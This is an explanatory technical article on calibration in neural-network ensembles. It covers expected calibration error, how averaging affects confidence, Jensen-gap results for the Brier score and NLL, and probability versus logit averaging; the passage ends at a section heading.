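# Why ensembles of diverse models can be better calibrated than same-architecture deep ensembles

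## Calibration, expected calibration error and ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several machine-learning models for the same task into one prediction with a simple rule, usually averaging. Ensembles tend to make fewer mistakes than their members do on average, and ensembles of neural networks often also give more trustworthy probabilities than a single network. The members can be networks of the same design that reach different solutions because they were trained from different random starts, or they can be networks of different designs. Some researchers report that mixing designs makes the probabilities even more trustworthy. Others dispute that differences between members have much to do with the improvement.

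### Confidence and calibration

The models in question are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural network classifiers do this by producing a probability for every class. If a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, its prediction is cat. Its confidence is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.7.

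Calibration is the agreement between such probabilities and what actually happens. If a model is well calibrated, then of all its predictions at 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal case as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. They give a medical reason for caring about it. An automated system can pass a case to a doctor when its confidence in a diagnosis is low, but this helps only if low confidence really does mark the cases that the system is likely to get wrong.

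The condition above concerns only the top class. Full calibration is stricter and requires the predicted probabilities of all classes to match the observed frequencies. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting predicted probabilities, distinguishes the two. Work on ensembles mostly uses the top-class version.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. On a test with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 and picks one at random is right 10% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. A model can also be right on 95% of inputs and be badly calibrated, if its confidence is 99.9% on all of them.

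### Expected calibration error

Nobody can check the ideal condition directly, because confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, finds the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and takes the gap between the two. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the share of predictions that fall into it:

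$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n$ is the number of predictions and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and many later papers do the same.

Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
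|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, which papers also write as 5%. On average, confidence and accuracy lie five percentage points apart.

Confidence is above accuracy in both bins, so this model is overconfident. A model whose confidence is below its accuracy is underconfident. ECE does not distinguish the two, because the formula drops the sign of the gap. If the confidences had been 0.85 and 0.60, with the same number of correct answers in each bin, the ECE would again be 0.05. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus overall accuracy, which is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 in the original example.

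The second figure also has a limitation, since it can be zero for a miscalibrated model. If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7, the errors cancel and the difference is zero, while the ECE is 0.10. Such mixtures do occur. Berta and colleagues point out that a model can be overconfident in one part of the confidence range and underconfident in another, and that ECE is sensitive to choices in how it is computed.

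Since a useless model can have a perfect ECE, researchers usually report two further measures that reward both accuracy and calibration. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class, averaged over the test set. For the photograph above, it is 0.36 if the animal is a cat and 1.61 if it is a dog. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It is 0.14 for a cat and 1.14 for a dog (some authors then divide by the number of classes). Lower is better for both measures. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a model gets the best expected score only by outputting the true probabilities.

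### Overconfidence in neural networks

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. Across the image and text datasets they tested, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

Their explanation starts from the training loss, NLL. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence in them, and its confidence on new inputs rises too. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks and in those with weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), although Guo and colleagues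 did not claim to have shown that these were the causes.

They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, removed most of the calibration error. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67 at $T = 1$ and 0.51 at $T = 2$. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on data held out from training. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't change a single model's accuracy. On the 110-layer ResNet, it cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

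The finding that neural networks are generally overconfident does not hold for some newer models. Minderer and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), found that newer image models such as the Vision Transformer were better calibrated than their predecessors. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), tested three strong image models of the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively.

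Hekler and colleagues also tested the models under distribution shift, where the test data differ systematically from the training data, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. They used 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, covering 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or blur, at five levels of severity. Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. As the images got worse, the older models became more overconfident, while the newer ones became less underconfident and their ECE fell. A temperature that suits clean images can then make calibration worse. For EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the highest severity. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation.

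Studies of language models still report overconfidence more often than underconfidence. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to give a probability with each answer. The average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The gap varied greatly with difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions, but when the models were asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2% and their true chance of success was 9.6%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which had models fill gaps in proofs, reports that none was well calibrated overall, although GPT-5.2 had an error of only 0.008 at its highest confidence level. The models in these studies wrote their probabilities as part of their answers, so the results are only weak evidence about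 classifiers that compute a probability for every class. They are, however, evidence against the claim that current models are consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident.

### Deep ensembles and diverse ensembles

The standard way to combine classifiers is to average their probabilities. With $M$ members, the ensemble's probability for class $y$ on input $x$ is

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

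If one member assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.6, the ensemble's probability is the average, 0.75. The ensemble's confidence is the largest such average across all classes, and its ECE is computed with the same formula as a single model's.

The members of a deep ensemble share one architecture (the arrangement of layers in the network) and one training recipe, and differ only in their random initial weights and the order in which they see the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a way to get good probabilities. The leading approach at the time, the Bayesian neural network, learns a probability distribution over its weights and is harder to build and slower to train. They trained each network with a proper scoring rule as the loss, optionally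 added slightly perturbed training examples to smooth the predictions, and averaged the networks' predictions. They suggested using five networks.

Networks with the same architecture and training data still differ because the training loss has many local optima, and different random initializations lead to different ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried to increase variety by training each member on a different random resample of the data, but this gave worse results, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. With only random initialization and data shuffling, their ensembles matched or beat approximate Bayesian networks and were less certain about kinds of inputs that had not appeared in training.

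The members of a diverse ensemble differ by design in architecture, hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure), data augmentation (random changes to the training examples, such as flips and rotations) or training data. A mixed-architecture ensemble is one whose members have different architectures. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) make nearly the same distinction between deep and diverse ensembles, which they call homogeneous and heterogeneous. Deep ensembles remain the common choice. One practical reason, mentioned by Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, is that a team can tune the settings for a single model and reuse them for every member.

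Brain imaging has an example of each way to build a diverse ensemble. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), one of the four ensembles takes the plain average of the probabilities from six different classifiers, each with its own temperature. The ensemble in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* outlines tumours on scans, and its members are trained on different resamples of the patients, with different augmentations and loss settings.

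Disagreement is how often an ensemble's members give different top classes for the same input. Member strength is how well the members perform on average when used alone.

### The claim and its limits

A diverse ensemble can reach a lower ECE than a deep ensemble, as the title of *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) suggests. This happens in some settings, but it is not guaranteed in a new one.

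A fair test has to compare diverse ensembles with same-architecture deep ensembles. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that ensembles of unlike networks had a lower ECE on an ImageNet task than the single models, but a deep ensemble might have done as well. The members' individual calibration also affects the comparison. In Hekler and colleagues' results, a Vision Transformer has less than half the ECE of a ConvNeXt before any correction, so swapping one for the other may change an ensemble's calibration for reasons unrelated to disagreement.

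The claim may also fail in some cases. Averaging can make predictions underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite earlier work by Wu and Gales in which an ensemble of individually calibrated models was underconfident. Calibration results on one dataset are also a poor guide to results on another. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ranked thousands of small image networks by ECE and found that the ranking on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, correlated little with the ranking on CIFAR-100 and not at all with the ranking on a scaled-down ImageNet.

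The strongest challenge to the claim that diversity improves calibration comes from Abe and colleagues. They accept that ensembles beat their own members. But after controlling for the uncertainty of the individual members, they found no evidence that diversity caused the better uncertainty estimates on shifted data. They also found that a single larger network could match the ensemble. They report the same for ensembles of mixed architectures. If they are right, a diverse ensemble may still have the lower ECE in a given comparison, but not because of its diversity.

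## Why averaging models that disagree lowers confidence

An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower on every input where the members disagree on the top class. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, and both effects push the ensemble towards underconfidence. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident enough, but worsens it when they are already calibrated.

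### The confidence of an average

Suppose three members classify the same input in a two-class task and give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. The ensemble averages these and predicts A with a confidence of 0.77. The third member predicts class B with a confidence of 0.60, so the members' average confidence is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.83.

The difference comes entirely from the third member. It contributes 0.60 to the average confidence but only 0.40 to the average probability of A, so the difference before rounding is (0.60 − 0.40) / 3 = 0.067.

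The argument works for any number of members and classes. A member's confidence is its highest probability, so it is at least as large as the probability that the member gives to the ensemble's predicted class. Averaging over the members gives

$$\max_y \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_y \, p_m(y \mid x).$$

When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its confidence is at most the members' average confidence. Ties aside, the two are equal only if all members rank the same class first. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) bases its analysis of ensemble calibration on this inequality.

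Averaging therefore loses no confidence when the members predict the same class with different probabilities. If the third member above had given A a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.40, the ensemble's confidence and the members' average confidence would both have been 0.82. Over a whole test set, the confidence lost equals the share of member predictions that differ from the ensemble's prediction, multiplied by the average margin between the probabilities those members give their own class and the ensemble's class. In the original example, the share is one third and the margin is 0.20. Two ensembles with the same share of differing predictions can lose different amounts of confidence because their average margins can differ.

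Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over all the classes. McAfee and Barnes (2025) note in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that the entropy of an averaged prediction is at least the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is higher than that average whenever the members' probabilities differ, even if their top classes are the same.

### The gap identity

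Call a model's average confidence minus its accuracy on a test set its gap. The ensemble's gap then follows from three quantities:

**ensemble gap = average member gap − confidence lost by averaging − accuracy gained by averaging**

To derive this, write $C$ and $A$ for the members' average confidence and average accuracy, and $C_{\text{ens}}$ and $A_{\text{ens}}$ for the ensemble's. Then

$$C_{\text{ens}} - A_{\text{ens}} = (C - A) - (C - C_{\text{ens}}) - (A_{\text{ens}} - A),$$

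because the added $C$ and $A$ cancel.

By the inequality above, the drop in confidence, $C - C_{\text{ens}}$, is never negative. The gain in accuracy, $A_{\text{ens}} - A$, is usually positive but can be negative. For example, if two members give the true class a probability of 0.55 in a two-class task and a third gives it 0.05, the average is 0.38, so the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right. The ensemble's gap is no higher than the average member's unless averaging lowers accuracy by more than it lowers confidence.

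The gap also sets a floor under the ECE, because bin gaps of opposite sign cancel in the overall gap but not in the ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\bigl|\text{conf}(B_b) - \text{acc}(B_b)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_b) - \text{acc}(B_b)\bigr)\Bigr| = |C - A|$$

ECE is at least the absolute value of the overall gap, and the two are equal if every bin errs in the same direction. A model with an overall gap of −0.07 therefore has an ECE of at least 0.07.

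The table applies the identity to invented but realistic numbers. In this example, averaging lowers confidence by 0.02 and raises accuracy by 0.01 for a deep ensemble. The members of the diverse ensemble disagree more, so averaging lowers its confidence by 0.04 and raises its accuracy by 0.03.

| Members (confidence / accuracy) | Member gap | Ensemble | Confidence lost | Accuracy gained | Result (confidence / accuracy) | Ensemble gap |
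|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.88 | +0.07 | Deep | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.93 / 0.89 | +0.04 |
| 0.95 / 0.88 | +0.07 | Diverse | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.88 / 0.88 | 0 | Deep | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.86 / 0.89 | −0.03 |
| 0.88 / 0.88 | 0 | Diverse | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.91 | −0.07 |

When the members are overconfident, averaging closes the gap between confidence and accuracy in the diverse ensemble but only narrows it in the deep ensemble. When the members are already calibrated, the same disagreement makes the diverse ensemble underconfident by seven points and the deep ensemble by three. The diverse ensemble is more accurate in both cases.

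With these figures, the diverse ensemble subtracts 0.07 from the members' gap, and the deep ensemble subtracts 0.03. The diverse ensemble's gap ends up closer to zero only if the members' gap is above 0.05. At exactly 0.05, the deep ensemble is overconfident by two points and the diverse one is underconfident by two. If the members are underconfident, like the recent image models that Hekler and colleagues tested, averaging should widen the gap, and more disagreement should widen it further.

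In the table, the members are equally accurate and equally confident in both kinds of ensemble. This is rarely true in real comparisons, so researchers have to report the members' own confidence and accuracy to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of a different average gap between members' confidence and accuracy.

### Ensembles of calibrated members

The lower half of the table is an example of a general result. Wu and Gales call a model globally top-label calibrated if its average confidence equals its accuracy on the test set, or equivalently if its ECE is zero when all predictions go into one bin. Their Proposition 1 is that if all the members and the ensemble are globally top-label calibrated, the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average.

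The identity gives a short proof of the proposition. If the member gap and the ensemble gap are both zero, the accuracy gained equals minus the confidence lost. The confidence lost is never negative, so the accuracy gained is never positive. An ensemble of calibrated members that is more accurate than its average member must therefore be underconfident. Wu and Gales add that the proposition also holds for weighted averages, which people may prefer when the members have different architectures and some are much stronger than others.

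Calibration over a single bin is the weakest form, but the conclusion also applies to models that meet stricter forms, because a model that is calibrated at every confidence level is also calibrated overall. The conclusion doesn't limit accuracy within a single confidence band, because the members and the ensemble generally place different inputs in the same band. Wu and Gales acknowledge that their theory doesn't settle this case.

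Their Proposition 2 concerns the probabilities of all classes. If, for every class, each member's average predicted probability equals the share of test inputs in that class, then the same is true of the ensemble. For example, if 30% of the photographs show cats and every member's probability for "cat" averages 0.30 over the test set, the ensemble's does too, because the ensemble's average is the mean of the members' averages. This holds however much the members disagree and however accurate the ensemble is. Top-label calibration behaves differently because each model's confidence is the probability of its own top class, and the members and the ensemble can have different top classes on the same input.

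Wu and Gales also prove that, for tasks with more than two classes, an ensemble of calibrated members may or may not be calibrated. Suppose that two members give class A a probability of 0.8, while a third gives A 0.1, B 0.4 and C 0.5. The ensemble's confidence in A is 0.57. If the third member swapped its probabilities for A and B, the ensemble's confidence would be 0.67. Every member's confidence and top class, and the ensemble's top class, are the same in both versions, so at most one of the two ensemble confidences can match the ensemble's accuracy.

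*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves an older and more general theorem about linear pooling, the statistical term for taking a weighted average of probability forecasts. If at least two distinct calibrated forecasts get nonzero weight, their average is uncalibrated and insufficiently sharp, meaning that its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1. Linear pooling therefore needs a further recalibration step even when every input forecast is calibrated.

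The theorem goes beyond Proposition 1 because it covers members that always rank the same class first and differ only in confidence. In a two-class task, averaging such members leaves accuracy unchanged and gives a confidence equal to their mean confidence, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy stays at zero. By the theorem, the ensemble is still miscalibrated, but its errors at different confidence levels cancel in the total. The miscalibration can be small, since the average of two nearly identical calibrated forecasts is nearly calibrated.

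Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. Two models forecast whether an event will happen, and each always gives a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75. The four combinations are equally common:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | True probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
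| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each model is perfectly calibrated. For instance, when model 1 forecasts 0.25, the event happens either never or half of the time, depending on model 2's forecast, so it happens 25% of the time overall. The average forecast is not calibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 0.25 and always happens when it is 0.75.

Each model has a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so its ECE is zero. The ensemble's confidence is 0.75 when the models agree and 0.50 when they disagree, or 0.625 on average, while its accuracy is still 0.75. Averaging the models therefore lowers confidence by 0.125 without improving accuracy, which raises the ECE from zero to 0.125.

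The ensemble's error comes entirely from inputs where the models agree, since its prediction of 0.50 is exactly right where they disagree. When the models agree, their different information together determines whether the event happens, so the correct probability is 0 or 1. But averaging 0.75 and 0.75 still gives 0.75. An average can't be more extreme than its most extreme member, so it can't reflect the extra certainty that should come from agreement between separate sources.

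Charpentier and Fernandes Machado state that averaging is harmless only if the true probability, given all the members' forecasts, equals their average. They also simulated a less artificial case, in which two simple models each used one of two input variables. Both models were nearly calibrated, but their average was clearly worse. They found no such damage on a real dataset of German loan applicants. Their measure of miscalibration (the average squared distance between the probabilities and their estimated calibrated values) was 0.012 for a logistic regression, 0.014 for a random forest and 0.013 for the average of the two. This result does not conflict with the theorem, because the two models were not perfectly calibrated, but it shows that the effect can be too small to see in practice.

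Wu and Gales constructed a larger artificial example with four classes, a million inputs and ten members. Each member sorted the inputs into random pairs and gave both inputs of a pair the average of their true class probabilities. Every member was therefore calibrated, because its predictions matched the true frequencies within each pair. The ensemble was not calibrated, with an error of 0.07 on a measure that covers the probabilities of all classes.

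The reason is similar to that in the two-model loan example. Each member predicts an equal mix of an input's true probabilities and those of a random partner. The partners differ between members, so their probabilities average to about 0.25 for each class. If a class has a true probability of 0.70, the ensemble predicts roughly half of 0.70 plus half of 0.25, or 0.48. Averaging removes most of the noise from the partners, and the predictions rank the inputs better, but the probabilities remain too close to uniform.

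Wu and Gales's image experiments agree with the theory, and so do McAfee and Barnes's climate forecasts. McAfee and Barnes trained three deep ensembles of 100 networks each on climate model simulations to forecast the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular swing between warm and cool conditions in the tropical Pacific. The networks predicted which of four classes its state would fall into, up to 24 months ahead. The individual networks were well calibrated. Each ensemble was still fairly well calibrated but had a higher ECE than almost all of its members, and it made better forecasts overall than any single member.

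The ensembles were underconfident, mainly on forecasts for the next few months. Their members were already slightly underconfident on those forecasts, so the starting gap in the identity was negative and averaging made it more negative. McAfee and Barnes suspected that the members' bias came from training one network for all 24 months at once. They trained separate ensembles of ten, each for a single forecast distance, but the ensembles' bias remained.

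McAfee and Barnes note that their finding conflicts with the prevailing view that deep ensembles improve ECE. They attribute the difference to the overconfident networks used in much of the earlier research. Their result also shows that overshooting does not require members of different designs, since all three were deep ensembles.

### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Averaging the members' predicted probabilities never gives a worse NLL or Brier score than the members' average score. Given the true class, both losses are convex functions of the predicted probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the individual losses. Researchers call the difference between these two losses the Jensen gap. The inequality holds on every input, whichever class is the true one.

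For the Brier score, the gap has a simple form. Write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives class $k$ and $\bar{p}_k$ for the ensemble's, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}(p_{m,k}-y_k)^2}_{\text{average member score}} - \underbrace{\sum_{k}(\bar{p}_k-y_k)^2}_{\text{ensemble score}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}(p_{m,k}-\bar{p}_k)^2}_{\text{variance of the members' predictions}}$$

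This follows from expanding the squares on the left. The $y_k^2$ terms cancel. The terms that multiply $y_k$ by a probability also cancel, because the members' probabilities for a class average to the ensemble's. This leaves the average of the squared probabilities minus the square of the average, which is the variance.

In the main text of their paper, Abe and colleagues write this identity with the sign reversed, as the ensemble's score minus the average member's. Lower Brier scores are better, so that version would mean averaging makes the score worse. The derivation in their appendix has the correct sign, as does McAfee and Barnes's.

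For the three members that gave class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, the figures are as follows:

| Loss | True class | Average member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | A | 0.243 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| Brier score | B | 1.310 | 1.176 | 0.134 |
| NLL | A | 0.340 | 0.266 | 0.074 |
| NLL | B | 2.167 | 1.455 | 0.712 |

The Brier gain doesn't depend on the true class, because $y_k$ does not appear on the right side of the identity. One can therefore compute it on unlabeled data. The NLL gain does depend on the true class, and here it is much larger when the two confident members are wrong.

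McAfee and Barnes measured disagreement by the variance and tracked it through a simulated century of global warming, as ocean conditions moved away from those in the training data. After about 2050, both the variance and the ensembles' advantage in NLL over their average member rose.

The ensemble is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average, but it can score worse than its best member. If A is the true class, each of the two confident members has a Brier score of 0.005, far better than the ensemble's 0.109. A larger variance also doesn't always mean a better ensemble. The ensemble's score is the average member score minus the variance, so adding a member that raises the variance by 0.02 but worsens the average member score by 0.03 makes the ensemble's score worse by 0.01.

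The same variance is also the amount by which an ensemble's uncertainty exceeds its members' average uncertainty. Abe and colleagues show this with uncertainty defined as one minus the sum of a prediction's squared probabilities, which is zero if one class has all the probability and largest if the classes share it equally. In the three-member example, the members' average uncertainty of 0.223 plus the variance of 0.134 equals the ensemble's uncertainty of 0.358, up to rounding.

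Together, the two results explain why averaging calibrated members that disagree can't produce a calibrated ensemble. Uncertainty, measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, is also the Brier score that a prediction should get on average if its probabilities are right. If the members are calibrated across all classes, their average score therefore matches their average uncertainty. Averaging their predictions lowers the score and raises the uncertainty, each by the variance. The ensemble's score is then lower than its own uncertainty by twice the variance, which is a form of underconfidence. The two are equal only if the members' predictions are identical.

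In the two-model example above, each model has an average Brier score and an average uncertainty of 0.375. The variance is 0.0625, so the ensemble's score improves to 0.3125 while its uncertainty rises to 0.4375.

Jensen's inequality guarantees that an ensemble's NLL and Brier score are no worse than the average of its members' scores, because both metrics average a convex loss over single inputs. There is no such guarantee for ECE, which compares the confidence of a group of predictions with that group's accuracy, because averaging changes both the confidences and the groups. ECE also treats underconfidence and overconfidence alike, so it can increase if averaging lowers the confidence of overconfident models too far.

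An ensemble can therefore have a better Brier score than its members but a worse ECE. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split a proper score into a miscalibration part and the part that would remain if each forecast were replaced with the actual frequency of the event for that forecast. In their two-model example, averaging the models raises the miscalibration part of the Brier score from 0 to 0.0625 and lowers the remaining part from 0.375 to 0.25. The average contains more information about the event than either model, but its probabilities need rescaling to match the actual frequencies.

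*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports a similar mixed result on real images, for an ensemble of two networks that classified cervical cells as normal or abnormal. Averaging pulled the confidences towards the middle of the range and made the probabilities less accurate. But it also made confidence a better guide to which predictions were right, because it lowered the confidence of errors that only one network had made confidently.

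## How predictions are combined and recalibrated

An ensemble's calibration also depends on whether it averages probabilities or logits, and on whether recalibration comes before averaging, after it or not at all. Either choice can change the ECE by more than the usual difference between a deep and a diverse ensemble. A comparison that averages or recalibrates the two kinds of ensemble differently is therefore weak evidence about the effect of diversity.

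### Averaging probabilities or logits

The ensembles discussed so far average their members' probabilities. An ensemble can instead average the logits and apply the softmax function to the result. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for all classes, so this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one:

$$p_{\text{logit}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\prod_{m} p_m(y \mid x)^{1/M}}{\sum_{k} \prod_{m} p_m(k \mid x)^{1/M}}$$

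If two members give class A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 in a two-class task, their average probability is 0.795. Averaging their logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds, which are 99 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. This gives odds of √(99 × 1.5) ≈ 12.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.92.

Logit averaging gives more influence to members with extreme probabilities. If the first member had assigned 0.999 instead of 0.99, the average probability would hardly have changed (0.80), but the logit average would have risen to 0.97. One very confident member can determine the prediction when the others disagree with it. If one member gives A 0.999 and two members give it 0.20, averaging probabilities predicts B with a confidence of 0.53, while averaging logits predicts A with a confidence of 0.80.

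Averaging probabilities never makes an ensemble more confident than its members are on average, but averaging logits can. For the three members in the earlier example, which give class A 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, averaging the logits gives a confidence of 0.86, above the members' average of 0.83. With three or more classes, the logit average can be more confident than every member. Suppose one member's probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another's are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. Averaging their probabilities leaves the first class at 0.50, but averaging their logits raises it to 0.78, because each of the other two classes gets a very low probability from one member.

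Which of the two is better depends on how often the confident member is right. For the members at 0.99 and 0.60, the NLL is as follows:

| Prediction | Probability of A | NLL if A is true | NLL if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the two members | – | 0.260 | 2.761 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.795 | 0.229 | 1.585 |
| Averaged logits | 0.924 | 0.079 | 2.579 |

Averaging logits also never gives a higher NLL than the members' average NLL, because NLL is a convex function of the logits too. In this example, it lowers NLL by 0.18 relative to that average, whichever class is true. Averaging probabilities lowers it by only 0.03 if the confident member is right, but by 1.18 if that member is wrong. Over many inputs like this one, averaging logits gives the lower NLL only if the confident member is right more than about 87% of the time.

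### Conflicting experimental results

Some experiments have favoured one rule and some the other. In tests on ensembles of different image architectures selected by an automated search, the two rules gave similar error rates, but averaging probabilities gave clearly better NLL and ECE.

*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (July 2026) reports the opposite result on ImageNet. Its ensembles classify examples that have two inputs, such as a video's sound and picture, and each member handles one input. "Heterogeneous" refers to these different inputs, not to different architectures. For ImageNet, the researchers created an artificial version of the task by splitting the training photographs into two parts and training one ResNet-50 on each. At test time, the two networks received different photographs of the same class.

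They also used CREMA-D, a small set of recordings in which actors speak lines with different emotions. These are some of the ECEs for ensembles of two networks:

| Task | ECE of each member | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, split 50% / 50% | 0.117, 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet, split 3% / 97% | 0.334, 0.083 | 0.216 | 0.031 |
| CREMA-D, all audio and all video data | 0.243, 0.141 | 0.101 | 0.032 |
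| CREMA-D, all audio and a third of the video data | 0.243, 0.474 | 0.128 | 0.260 |

The conflict may arise because overconfident members need the loss of confidence that comes from averaging probabilities, while underconfident members do not. The CREMA-D results fit this explanation fairly well. They cover six pairings of audio and video networks at two ensemble sizes, and averaging probabilities and averaging logits each had the lower ECE in six of the twelve comparisons. Averaging probabilities had the lower ECE in every comparison for the two pairings whose members had the highest average ECE, and averaging logits did so for the two with the lowest. The remaining pairings were split. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but networks trained on so little data are usually overconfident, so the high ECE probably reflects overconfidence.

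The members' starting confidence does not explain the ImageNet result, however. In the even split, each network classified about 69% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 0.117. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so the members' average confidence was at most 0.81. Averaging their probabilities can't raise that figure. With averaged logits, the two networks together classified 87% of the images correctly. Unless averaging probabilities instead lowered accuracy by about six points, it would have made the ensemble underconfident, even if the members were overconfident. Averaging logits raised the ensemble's average confidence to at least 0.84, above the members' average.

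The accuracy gain was this large because two photographs of the same kind of object contain more evidence than one. If each network identifies a dog in a different photograph, the ensemble should be more certain than either network. Members given the same photograph share most of their evidence, so they gain much less accuracy from averaging, typically a few percentage points. Averaging their probabilities is more likely to work well if they start out overconfident. The choice of combination rule therefore depends on both the expected accuracy gain and the members' calibration.

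The study's ECE comparison includes neither a deep ensemble nor temperature scaling, so it is weak evidence about how diversity affects calibration. A single temperature fitted to the averaged probabilities might have removed much of the 0.121 ECE.

Recalibration can also change accuracy. On CREMA-D, averaging logits was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging raw probabilities was the least accurate. Fitting one temperature for the audio networks and one for the video networks before averaging their probabilities gave accuracy in between. The temperatures made the confidence of the two kinds of network more comparable, so one kind's overconfidence had less effect on the average.

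### Recalibrating before or after averaging

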